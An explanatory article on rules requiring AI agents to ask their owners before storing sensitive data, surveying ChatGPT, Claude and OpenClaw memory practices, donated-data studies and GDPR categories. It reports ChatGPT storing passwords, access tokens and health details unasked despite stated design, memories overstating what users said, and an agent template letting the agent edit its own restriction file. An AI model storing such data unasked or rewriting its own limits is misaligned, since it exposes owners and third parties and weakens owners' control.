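# When an AI agent must ask its owner before storing sensitive data

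## What it means for an agent to ask before it stores something

An ask-first rule requires an AI agent to get its owner's approval before it puts certain information into lasting storage. Such rules matter because agents now keep notes, files and profiles after a conversation ends, mostly without anyone telling them to. Some of this information is sensitive, meaning that storing it could harm or expose someone. Examples include health details, passwords and other people's secrets.

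An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by reading mail, editing files, filling in forms or calling other programs. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), defines it as a system that uses language models to meet a goal by breaking it into subtasks. A chatbot can explain how to renew a driving licence, but the agent in the opening example of New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* might fill in the application, schedule the test and file for a fee waiver. To do that, it needs the person's calendar, medical records and bank statements.

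The owner is the person the agent acts for and whose approval it needs. Technical papers usually call this person the "user" or "principal". The owner may not own the software. One company may build the agent and another may host it, and both shape what it does, but the owner sets its goals and bears the consequences of what it stores.

### Working context and persistent memory

A language model by itself remembers nothing between calls. It works from its working context, the text that the surrounding software supplies at each step, which consists of the owner's request, earlier messages, and tool results. That text is gone when the session ends. Persistent memory is anything the agent or its software keeps after the session ends, and a memory write is one act of adding or changing a record there.

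The distinction between working memory and storage still applies to newer models that accept very long contexts. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer context enlarges working memory but provides no storage across sessions and no way to delete a record or limit who may read it.

Persistent memory takes several forms, and the same fact can sit in more than one of them:

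- notes that the agent writes for itself, often as plain text;
- profile entries, which are short statements about the owner ("prefers the aisle seat") that the software updates over time and shows to the model in later sessions;
- files that the agent saves in the course of its work, such as drafts and downloads;
- search indexes, which hold each record as a list of numbers standing for its meaning, so that the agent can find it again by similarity;
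- summaries of a conversation, a day or a week, which save space;
- logs of what the system did, which AEPD describes as a kind of shadow memory, since they exist for tracing faults but may contain every prompt in full.

*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) observes that these forms differ in how far a person can inspect or correct them. An owner can open a text note and delete a line, but hardly anyone could do that with a search index. Although the index stores the text as numbers, an attacker can recover much of the original from them.

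### Four items in one day

The examples from here on come from one day's work by a personal assistant agent with access to its owner's mail, calendar and files.

An owner asks an AI assistant to move a Thursday call, mentioning that they have a clinic appointment after being diagnosed with epilepsy. If the assistant stored the diagnosis, it could book trains instead of hire cars for future trips. Failing to keep health information can also be dangerous. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an owner who tells an agent to forget a peanut allergy, forgets having done so, and later lets it order lunch. But a record of the epilepsy diagnosis could hurt the owner if it reached an employer, an insurer, or a colleague who shares the calendar.

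Next the owner asks why a weekly report has come out empty. The assistant opens the reporting program's settings file and finds the password to the customer database. Storing the password would save only a small step next time, since the assistant could open the file again, but it could do great harm, mostly to the customers. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes always-on agents that keep their memory in text files, with no access control and no redaction of sensitive content. If the assistant stored the password in such a file, anyone who could read the file could use the password to get into the database.

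An owner forwards a friend's message to an assistant and asks it to find a free evening for dinner. The message also mentions the friend's divorce, which few people know about yet. If the assistant remembered the divorce, it would not address the next invitation to both spouses. But the friend confided in the owner, not in the owner's software, and bears most of the risk if the news turns up in a draft to a mutual acquaintance. Even if the owner approves the record, the friend has not consented to it.

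Finally, the owner turns down a three o'clock slot and says mornings are better for meetings. Storing this preference would prevent a small annoyance every week and could hurt almost nobody.

If the assistant kept all four, they would be together in one store. The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, lists this concentration of personal information in assistants among the new risks of agents. It also lists the risk that an agent infers health details and similar protected data without anyone intending it.

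### Why storing is unlike sending or deleting

Programs commonly ask for confirmation before they delete a file or send a payment. They seldom ask before they save a note to memory, because doing so uses very few resources and sends nothing to anyone outside. The recipient of a message may reply, and an owner sooner or later notices a deleted file, but a new line in the assistant's notes changes nothing on the owner's screen. New America calls agent memory "fragmentary, persistent, and invisible".

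The harm from storing sensitive data comes later, and often in another setting. In New America's example, a person asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. When the same person later applies for disability accommodations, the agent brings up the old search, unprompted, to recommend insurance coverage. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual safety reasoning fails here. If an agent resets after every task, its designer only needs to check that its current instructions are clean and its current tool calls are authorised. Once an agent keeps records, an old record can determine the details of a new action or even authorise it, as when a saved credential still opens an account long after the owner meant the access to end. Filtering the current request does not help, because the problem is already in the stored records.

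Copies of stored data can survive after the owner deletes the original. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the agent writes a summary of the day and, separately, the fact "Alice's door code is 74200". A week later it uses the summary to write a profile entry. If Alice then deletes her message, the code remains in the summary, the fact and the profile entry, and possibly in the search index, unused database pages and the previous night's backup. Deleting can even add a copy. Version 2.2.1 of mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a claim in the owner's profile stays active after the interaction behind it is gone.

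An agent can also reword data as it copies it. It might use the day described above to write the profile entry "book before noon, medication in the afternoon". That entry links a harmless preference to the diagnosis without naming it, so a later search for "epilepsy" would miss it.

Storing data is in one respect less serious than sending a message, because a sent message cannot be taken back, while an owner who spots a bad record within the hour may still remove it before anything has read it. The argument for asking therefore rests on timing more than on the gravity of any single write. Before the first write, there is only one candidate record, and the owner can easily stop it from being stored. Asking only when the agent is about to use or disclose the fact would avoid questions about records it never uses, and the owner would know what the fact was for. But by then, anyone with access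 to the store could have read the record, and other records would already have been derived from it. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that retains a medical restriction, where a later session can recover the restriction from a summary derived from it. Asking before use can supplement asking before storage, but it comes too late to replace it.

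### The rule, the gate and the owner's final say

An ask-first rule specifies which kinds of memory writes need the owner's approval. The approval gate is the software that holds those writes until the owner answers.

Together they are a form of human-in-the-loop control, in which an automated process cannot pass a certain point without a person's input. AEPD grades agents by autonomy, from those that propose while a human operates to those that operate while a human only observes. Agents that operate but must consult a human or obtain approval fall in between. An ask-first rule puts one class of actions at that intermediate level and leaves the agent's autonomy over other actions unchanged. Calling a system human-in-the-loop guarantees little by itself. New America warns that a person in the loop can create a false sense of safety when events move too fast for intervention or the agent's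 decisions are too opaque to judge.

Frazier and Joseph describe an extreme version of the rule, in which the agent lets the owner specify after each prompt which facts to keep, for how long and for what purposes. They expect the friction to make people either give up on the agent or share everything by default, as many already do with cookie notices. This habit of approving requests without reading them is called approval fatigue. A rule that covers only sensitive data is meant to avoid it by having the agent ask rarely, but the agent can then make two kinds of error. A missed write is a sensitive record that the agent stores without asking when the rule required it to ask, such as a password saved in its notes. A needless question is a request to store something that didn't require approval, such as a preference for morning meetings. Widening the rule to prevent more missed writes will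 usually produce more needless questions.

An agent asks before storing something to protect its owner's sovereignty, meaning the owner's final say over what the agent keeps, for how long and for what use, including the power to withdraw permission. Asking isn't enough to ensure this. An owner who approves every record but can never withdraw an approval has little control. Asking each time isn't always necessary either, since an owner who decides once that the agent must never keep passwords is fully in control of that matter without being asked again. Such a decision, made in advance for a whole class of actions, is a standing rule, and it can be set to allow, ask or never.

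### The path of a request

Suppose the assistant has just moved the Thursday call. Its memory software now proposes a record: "Owner has epilepsy, diagnosed this month."

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes the storage step formally. Let M be the current memory and φ what the task has produced so far, such as tool results, plans and feedback. A formation operator F selects what looks useful for later from φ and turns it into candidate records, F(M, φ). An evolution operator E then merges these candidates with the existing memory, so the new memory is E(F(M, φ)). The natural place to ask the owner for approval is between F and E, when the record has a definite wording but has not yet been added to memory.

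Before storing an item, the agent checks it against the rule for storing data. It could store a preference for morning meetings immediately, but a standing rule might forbid it from ever storing a password. It must ask the owner before storing a diagnosis.

When the assistant asks, it shows the owner the exact record it would store, where the information came from, how long it would keep the record, and what for. It has to wait for the owner's answer before storing the diagnosis, but it can finish rearranging the week in the meantime because the diagnosis is still in its working context.

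The owner may approve the record, reject it or change it. Striking out the diagnosis and approving "no hire cars" for the next twelve months would keep most of the benefit with much less risk. Lin and colleagues describe a similar automatic method, in which software replaces the raw value with a placeholder before storage and keeps the real value elsewhere. If the owner doesn't answer, an ask-first rule must keep the record out of storage, because otherwise missing a request would count as approving it.

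If the owner says yes, the gate passes the approved wording to the store, with its purpose and expiry date. It records the decision either way, so that the assistant does not ask again the next day and the owner can look up the decision and reverse it. The record of a refusal should name the kind of data and omit the content, because an entry that reads "owner declined to store epilepsy diagnosis" stores the diagnosis. The evening summary should also go through the gate. The day's transcript still contains the morning's conversation, and if the software summarizes it without this check, the diagnosis enters persistent memory a few hours after the owner said no.

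## What assistants store today and who decides it

ChatGPT, Claude and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps its memory in text files, all save information without first asking the owner to approve each record. By the time someone adds an ask-first rule to an agent like these, its memory already contains records. Those records are the best evidence of what the rule must catch and how often it would interrupt the owner.

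### Taking stock of an agent's memory

The first step is to list every place where an agent keeps data. The list a product shows its owner may be incomplete. According to *Memory in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's main help page for the feature, the summary of remembered facts in the settings omits some details. The page's instructions for removing a fact give a fuller list. The owner has to check the summary, the saved memories, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI may also keep deleted saved memories in its logs for up to 30 days. An agent on the owner's own computer may keep data in other places too, such as a search index and backups.

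Next, the designer samples records from each store and traces each one to whatever produced it. For every record, the designer notes whether the content is sensitive and whether the owner, the agent during a conversation, or a background job started the write. It also helps to note where the content came from, since a fact from a friend's email raises different problems from one the owner typed.

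A small sample can miss rare records. If a share p of all records is sensitive, a random sample of n records misses every one of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 7%, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain some. When p is 0.7%, the same sample has an even chance of containing none, and it takes about 430 records to be 95% sure of finding one. Passwords are rarer still, so the designer should search the whole store for them by pattern, such as the word "password" or the fixed prefixes that many access keys have.

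### What donated ChatGPT records contain

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT's memory using data donated by 80 regular users. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a site for finding study participants, and the users requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. ChatGPT saved memories through an internal tool called "bio", and each use left a trace in the exported conversation. The researchers collected these traces and matched each one to the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 donors.

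To find out whether the user or ChatGPT had initiated each memory, researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "note that" and "save". They found that 84 memories, or 4%, followed such a request. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without a request that the search could detect.

To find sensitive records, the researchers gave the memories and the GDPR's definitions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It marked 28% of the memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, a legal class that includes health, religion and sexual orientation. Health was the most common kind, in 61% of the special-category memories. More than half of participants (54%) had at least one special-category memory. That percentage must refer to the 65 donors with memories, not all 80 participants, because 91% reportedly had memories containing personal data, and 91% of 80 would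 be 73 people. So about 35 people had roughly 140 special-category memories between them, or about four each.

Legal categories don't cover everything a person might want to keep private. GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the memories. Most of it was wishes and goals, but one entry, for example, recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions.

Some memories went beyond what the user had said. In a separate test, GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as stated in or paraphrased from the user's own messages and earlier memories, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Although part of the 9% came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had not seen, an agent that asks before storing will sometimes show its owner a claim the owner never made.

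The 96% and 7% figures are inexact. A keyword search misses requests phrased differently, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", and the search terms that Dash and colleagues list are all English, although 30 of the 65 donors wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of unrequested memories may therefore be somewhat below 96%. The sensitivity labels are less reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 English entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% on average. A random sample of 100 would contain only about seven special-category records, too few to show how reliable the 7% figure is. The donors were also mostly men from the United States and Europe, and all of them had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT.

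Even so, the data allow a rough estimate of how often an ask-first rule would interrupt users. The conversations in which ChatGPT saved something contained 22,971 user messages, and it wrote to memory about once every 11 messages, so asking before every write would have interrupted users that often. Asking only about personal data would have interrupted them about once every 40 messages, and asking only about special-category data about once every 160. Over all of a person's use the rates would be lower, because this count leaves out conversations in which ChatGPT saved nothing.

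Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a larger analysis, found that users requested memories even less often. The more than 1,200 donated exports, including some from India, Brazil and Pakistan, contained 12,112 memories belonging to 766 people. GPT-5 labeled the memories. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them, and about 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit.

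Garimella classed 84 memories, or 0.7%, as highly sensitive. This class covers such things as addiction, immigration status and an active mental-health crisis, so it is much narrower than the 7% in Dash and colleagues' data, which includes health data in general. One memory contained the username and password for a student's database. Another contained an access token for Mixpanel, an analytics service, which anyone could have used to reach the account's data. Both users had typed the credentials to get help with a task, and ChatGPT stored them. Other memories listed drugs with their exact doses.

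Garimella found more information about other people than he had expected: 703 memories, from more than a quarter of the users, contained identifying details about someone else, such as a child's age, a spouse's employer or an ex-partner's behaviour. Among the 577 people with at least three memories, the model rated 83% at medium risk of being identified from their memories in combination, and another 2.3% at high risk. A city, an employer and a spouse's first name reveal little separately, so a rule applied to each record on its own will miss this risk.

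He calls the work a first pass. It took a few hours, he only spot-checked the labels, and he didn't measure how closely the model agreed with human annotators. The examples are better evidence than the percentages, although the low number of requests fits what Dash and colleagues found using a different method.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory in February 2024. Campus Technology's *ChatGPT Piloting Selective 'Memory' Feature* (2024) reported that the company would turn it on by default. In its announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI said it would steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. OpenAI's Joanne Jang told Fortune (2024) that the feature was also designed to refuse to save data such as passwords.

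These statements are hard to reconcile with the donated records. Dash and colleagues found about 140 memories with special-category data but only 84 detectable requests to save a memory of any kind. Even if every request had concerned sensitive data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive records unasked. Missed requests and labelling errors could reduce that number, but there would have to be many of them to bring it to zero. Garimella's two credentials are direct exceptions to what Jang described. OpenAI never claimed that the model would always comply, and a model that usually leaves out health details can still store some for many users. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants.

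OpenAI has since changed the wording. On 23 January 2026, its memory FAQ still stated that ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive details proactively. By late October 2026, OpenAI had removed the statement from its main help page. It now warns there that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and recommends a temporary chat without personalisation to avoid this. In September 2026, the older statement was still on *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page for an annual review of a person's chats. It is unclear from the new wording whether the training also changed, but the new wording matches the measurements better, so it is the better guide for designers.

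Since September 2024, ChatGPT has told users when it updates a saved memory, but the notice comes only after the write.

### Memory that builds itself in the background

Both analyses concern ChatGPT's saved memories, a list of separate entries. In June 2026 OpenAI began replacing that list with a system that reads many conversations in the background and builds a picture of the user. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) covered the launch on 4 June. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with sections for matters such as work, hobbies and travel. The system also revises old facts. OpenAI's account of the redesign, *Dreaming*, gives the example of "You're going to Singapore in July", which becomes a statement about a past trip once July is over.

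This makes it harder to check what has been stored and to ask the owner before storing it. Dash and colleagues could trace a memory to the message that triggered it because ChatGPT wrote it during the conversation. A sentence in a synthesised profile may draw on a dozen conversations and be written during none of them. The owner may also be away when the process runs, so there is no natural moment to ask. An approval gate would have to hold back the changed passages and show them at the owner's next visit.

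The new system also has more material to work with. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (May 2026) reported that ChatGPT's default model would draw on past chats, uploaded files and, if the user connected it, Gmail. A friend's email about a divorce could therefore affect the assistant's answers even if the owner never mentioned it in a chat. An experiment by Dash and colleagues suggests that wider collection might increase the share of memories that are sensitive. They had open models imitate how ChatGPT writes memories and tried them on about 13,600 of the donors' messages. ChatGPT had saved nothing from most of these messages, although GPT-4o had found personal data in them. The share of memories with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. The experiment left out messages with neither a memory nor personal data, and the models handled each message separately,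 so the result is only a loose guide to a system that combines whole conversations.

OpenAI treats the new memory as unsuitable for some sensitive data. It turns memory off by default in its healthcare product and tells customers not to enter patients' health information when using the feature.

### Claude and Gemini

Of these products, Claude comes closest to an ask-first rule. Anthropic introduced its current policy on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Memory is on by default for individual accounts, and Claude saves everyday facts during a conversation, including the owner's projects and the people in their life. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists health, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity among the topics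 Claude doesn't store by default.

The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the owner switch sensitive topics on. Once the owner does, Claude saves them without asking and shows a notice each time. Older versions of the mobile app can't display that notice, so Claude saves no sensitive topics there. If the owner later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved. Even if the owner asks, Claude does not save certain data, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

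The owner therefore makes one choice for all sensitive topics. Remembering them can be useful. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user preparing for a trip. A nurse had suggested four vaccinations, and ChatGPT recommended a fifth based on lab results the user had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed. Anthropic's announcement of the August change, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives the example of a gluten allergy that Claude takes into account when it suggests recipes. But an owner who turns the setting on for an allergy also lets Claude store notes on religion and politics, and has to delete unwanted ones afterwards.

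Deleting a conversation no longer deletes the memories Claude made from it, as it did under the previous memory system. Neither Dash and colleagues nor Garimella studied Claude, so their results can't show how reliably it recognises a sensitive topic.

With permission, Google's Gemini can use a person's Search history and Google account data as well as conversations, according to TechRadar's *You can now give Claude access to memories of previous conversations*. The article dates from when Claude looked at old chats only on request, so it is weak evidence of Gemini's current defaults.

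### The written rules in OpenClaw's template

The owner of an OpenClaw agent can read and change the rules for its memory. The agent's workspace is a folder of text files, some of which the software loads into the model's context at the start of a session. One of the loaded files, AGENTS.md, contains instructions in plain English, and OpenClaw publishes a template for it.

In the version of 8 July 2026, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* directs the agent to keep raw daily logs and a curated long-term file called MEMORY.md, and to record decisions, context and things to remember. One line deals with confidential data: "Skip secrets unless asked to keep them." The owner therefore has to raise the matter, whereas under an ask-first rule the agent would. The template doesn't define "secrets". A password is clearly one, but the model has to decide whether a diagnosis or a friend's divorce also counts.

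The July version also included the general instruction "When in doubt, ask", which might have led a cautious model to check before recording a diagnosis. By 25 November 2026 that instruction was gone from OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, but the line on secrets remained. The later version requires the agent to ask before taking public or outgoing actions that the owner didn't request, and to confirm destructive or irreversible ones. Both versions explicitly allow the agent to update the memory files without asking.

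The November version adds instructions for the agent to record the owner's preferences, relationships and current projects in USER.md as commands such as "Always" or "Never". An epilepsy diagnosis might be recorded there as "Never book hire cars". The template bars the agent from loading MEMORY.md in group chats but sets no such limit on USER.md, where a note about a friend's marriage would probably go. The template also directs the agent to update AGENTS.md when it learns a lesson, so the agent may edit the file that contains its own restrictions. Even if the restrictions are unedited, the model can overlook them.

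None of these products routinely asks its owner about individual records. Their policies would apply to the four items from the assistant's day roughly as follows.

| Item | ChatGPT | Claude | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis | May enter memory, as OpenAI now warns | Stays out unless the owner has switched sensitive topics on | Depends on whether the model counts it as a secret |
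| Database password | Should stay out, by OpenAI's 2024 account, but Garimella found two credentials | Anthropic's published exclusions don't name passwords | Stays out unless the owner asks to keep it |
| Friend's divorce | May enter memory, from a chat or a connected mailbox | Unclear: Claude remembers people in the owner's life, and Anthropic's list of sensitive topics is open-ended | Unclear: relationships belong in USER.md, secrets stay out |
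| Preference for morning meetings | May enter memory | May enter memory | Belongs in USER.md |

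## Deciding which data call for a question

OpenClaw and Anthropic both leave the model to decide whether a friend's divorce is too sensitive to store. An ask-first rule needs a clearer definition of sensitive data, because the approval gate can hold back only writes marked as sensitive.

The agent is meant to ask when storing data could harm or expose someone, but software can't test for that directly because the harm depends on who later reads the record and what they do with it. Designers therefore use substitute criteria that software can check before the agent stores the data. They can list particular types of data, adopt the categories of data protection law, or compare the setting where someone disclosed the information with the one where the agent would keep it.

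### Fixed lists

A fixed list names the types of data the agent must always ask about, such as passwords, card numbers and passport numbers. Many of these have a recognisable form. For example, a payment card number ends in a check digit that depends on the other digits, so a short program can find one without understanding the sentence around it. The program will also treat the same record the same way every time, and the owner can read the list to see what it covers.

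Most private facts have no such form. "We told the kids on Sunday" may disclose a divorce without using a word that anyone would put on a list. A longer list catches more, and *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 37 types in eight categories. Its system, SP-Mem, looks for these types as it turns a conversation into records, then puts a disguised version in the searchable memory and the exact value in a separate, protected store. It treats everything else, including the user's preferences, as non-private. A fixed list makes the system easy to test, but someone still has to decide what belongs on it.

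Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrivacy*, rank the types instead. They sort information into four levels by how well it identifies a person, how much harm it could do and how easily someone could exploit it:

- Level 1 holds ordinary preferences, habits and matters of style.
- Level 2 holds information that can identify or locate someone, such as names, contact details and account identifiers.
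- Level 3 holds information whose leak would probably do significant harm, such as medical and financial records, precise movements and the content of private messages.
- Level 4 holds passwords, verification codes, private keys and anything else that gives immediate access to an account or system.

Chen and colleagues built this scheme to decide which values to replace with placeholders before a message leaves the owner's device, and they let the owner choose the level at which replacement begins. An ask-first rule could also treat data differently by level. The diagnosis, at level 3, calls for a question, but the database password, at level 4, may not, because few owners have a good reason to keep a password in an agent's notes. AEPD recommends that organisations search long-term memory for unneeded credentials and delete them, which fits a ban better than a question.

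### The categories of the GDPR

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless one of its listed exceptions applies. These categories are: data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

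Article 4's definition of personal data is far too broad for deciding when an assistant should ask its owner a question. Nearly everything an assistant records about its owner relates to an identifiable person, including the preference for morning meetings. When Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o the definition, it marked only 28% of the ChatGPT memories as personal data, apparently because it looked for identifying details such as names and occupations. A lawyer would probably have marked most of the others too.

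Article 9 leaves out too much. It doesn't cover bank balances, home addresses or a divorce, and criminal convictions fall under a separate article. The password to a shared database account may not be personal data at all, since it relates to no particular person, but it gives access to every customer's records. Article 9 also doesn't cover wishes and goals as such, which Dash and colleagues found in many ChatGPT memories.

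### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a different approach, called contextual integrity. On this view, every setting has norms about who may share what with whom, and sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. No type of information is therefore private in itself. For example, a doctor may properly learn a patient's diagnosis but should not pass it on to the patient's employer.

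Judging a flow of information requires knowing whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. The divorce is the friend's, and the friend told the owner about it in confidence. If the assistant stored it, the memory and anyone who can read it would become new recipients, and the friend's terms would not bind the memory. The assistant needs to read the message to find a free evening for dinner, but it doesn't need to store the news of the divorce. It saw the password only because it was repairing a report, so storing that would also break the terms. The owner mentioned the morning preference to an assistant that handles scheduling, and would expect it to be stored.

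The diagnosis is a less clear case. The owner disclosed it to reschedule one call. Some owners would be glad if the assistant considered it when booking travel, and others would be appalled. The norms don't settle the matter, so the owner has to decide, which makes this the best case for a question.

The table shows what the assistant would do under each approach. "Ask" under Article 4 or Article 9 means the rule uses that article as its trigger.

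| Item | List of credentials and account numbers | Article 4 | Article 9 | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis | Store | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Database password | Ask | Ask only if the account belongs to one person | Store | Leave out |
| Friend's divorce | Store | Ask | Store | Leave out, or ask if the owner needs it |
| Preference for morning meetings | Store | Ask | Store | Store |

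No item gets the same answer in every column. Contextual integrity gives the most sensible answers, but software has trouble working them out because the norms are mostly unwritten and nobody knows who will eventually receive the information when the agent stores it.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EP-Mem*, measured how much it helps to write the norms down. In their system, the owner sorts contacts by trust and defines the categories of information each group may learn. The researchers tested it with a DeepSeek model on ten fictional life stories set in China. The model put 94 of 100 events in the right category but did much worse at deciding who could be told about an event. Given the whole story and a simple prompt, it got 22% of 50 such questions exactly right. It got 68% right when it applied the owner's policy through EP-Mem's procedure, and 82% after the researchers added guidance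 drawn from earlier interactions. These samples are small and concern disclosure to other people, not storage. Still, they suggest that a model can sort facts into an owner's categories fairly well but judges information flows poorly without explicit rules.

A practical rule can therefore combine the approaches. Software can search for credentials by their form and use a model to recognise health, religion and other sensitive topics. It can also apply a simple part of contextual integrity by checking where the information came from. A fact from a friend's message deserves more caution than one the owner typed, and the memory software can record that difference without modelling the friendship. Sun and colleagues assign facts that fit none of the owner's categories to a level only the owner can see. An approval gate could similarly ask the owner about records it can't classify.

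### Traits the agent inferred

An assistant can store a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. If it sees a pharmacy receipt, a neurologist's address and a request never to book hire cars, it might write "probably has epilepsy" to memory. The ICO's warning about such inferences applies particularly to agents with open-ended goals, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. The ICO's January 2026 report isn't formal guidance, as A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* points out.

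The law is fairly clear on one form of inference. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a Lithuanian law that required officials to publish details about their partners. The court held that publishing a partner's name amounted to processing special category data, because the name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. A gate that follows Article 9 therefore has to check what a record reveals as well as what it states.

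Inferences can also be wrong, and writing them down can make them look more certain. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test called PASB, in which a user makes a claim in one session and the researchers test the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less. An agent could similarly record "has epilepsy" after its owner wonders aloud whether a blackout was a seizure.

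A false record of epilepsy can make someone lose an insurance policy just as a true one can, so the rule should treat a guess about a sensitive trait as sensitive. The agent usually doesn't need to store the guess. If the owner has asked it never to book hire cars, it can store that request without the reason it inferred. It makes sense to ask the owner only when the inferred trait itself would be useful later, and the agent should then label it as an inference in the record.

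### Harmless facts that reveal something together

Suppose the assistant stores three facts over a month: the owner is busy every other Tuesday at two, often travels to a certain street, and never wants a hire car. A gate that checks each record separately would approve all three. Someone who read them together and knew that the street has an epilepsy clinic could guess that the owner has epilepsy.

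To catch this, the gate has to check what the candidate record r and the existing memory M reveal together that M alone did not. Comparing each candidate with all of M could be slow, but the gate could compare it only with records about the same person.

When these combinations concern the owner, whether they reveal a sensitive trait is a better test than whether they identify someone. Chen and colleagues put details such as a person's institutional background at level 2 because each may be only weakly identifying alone but identify the person in combination. That works for deciding what to send to a remote server. But the owner's own assistant usually knows the owner's name already, so almost every new fact would belong to an identifiable person and the assistant would ask constantly. Identification matters more for facts about other people, because "a friend is getting divorced" reveals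 much less than the same sentence with a city and an employer.

The gate detects a combination only when the last piece arrives, and that piece may look trivial. An owner who sees only a request to store a street address will probably approve it. The agent therefore has to ask about the whole combination or store a vaguer version, such as the district instead of the street. Periodic checks of the whole memory would also catch combinations that the gate missed, but only after the agent had stored them.

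### Information about other people

The friend whose marriage is ending can't see the assistant's questions, and the owner can't answer them on the friend's behalf. Under the GDPR, consent must come from the person the data are about (the data subject) or from someone with authority to act for them, as a parent may for a young child.

An assistant that stored nothing about other people would be of little use, because it couldn't remember a sister's birthday or which colleague handles invoices. Storing facts like these does little harm, and the people concerned would generally expect a friend or colleague to write them down. A child's peanut allergy is health data about another person, but a parent has the authority to approve storing it and a strong reason to do so.

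Sensitive facts about other adults are different because the agent can often leave them out and still do its job. AEPD gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list, with everyone else's data on it, or ask the organiser about that one employee. By the same reasoning, the assistant can store the date of the dinner without storing why the friend is coming alone. If the owner wants to avoid an awkward invitation later, the note "invite separately" is enough. That note still hints at the divorce, so it should have an expiry date.

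Explicit requests for secrecy are a useful signal. Sun and colleagues' system looks for them and blocks disclosure to the people named in them. The gate could similarly leave a fact out by default when it comes with a phrase such as "please keep this to yourself". Many confidences come without such a phrase because friends tend to assume discretion, so the gate then has to rely on the topic and the information's source.

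At work, the owner's approval is even less likely to be enough. AEPD describes a customer service agent that keeps past complaints in long-term memory to improve its future answers. The organisation has to consider whether using earlier customers' personal data for this purpose is necessary and lawful. An employee can't settle either question on the customers' behalf by clicking "approve".

### Explicit consent and the household exemption

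Article 4 of the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count, according to the regulation's preamble. Under Article 7, anyone who relies on consent must be able to prove it, must request it in plain language and separately from other matters, and must let the person withdraw it.

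Article 9 sets stricter rules for special category data. One of its exceptions permits processing if the person has given explicit consent for one or more specified purposes, though EU or national law can rule this out in some situations. The regulation doesn't define "explicit". In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, took it to mean an express statement, for example on a signed or electronic form.

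By this standard, an owner who mentions epilepsy while rescheduling a call hasn't explicitly consented to a lasting record of it. Accepting terms that allow an assistant to "personalise your experience" isn't explicit consent either, because the purpose is too vague. A clear yes to a request to store "has epilepsy" for twelve months to plan travel comes much closer. The law doesn't always require the agent to ask, because Article 9 has other exceptions, such as protecting the life of someone who is physically or legally unable to consent.

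An organisation that hands a task to an agent needs no new legal basis if the processing stays the same. AEPD gives the example of an agent that takes over travel bookings from an employee and uses the same services. If the agent adds processing, that addition needs a legal basis, and an Article 9 exception if it involves special category data. Keeping a traveller's diagnosis in memory after the trip seems to be such an addition, unless the employee had kept similar notes.

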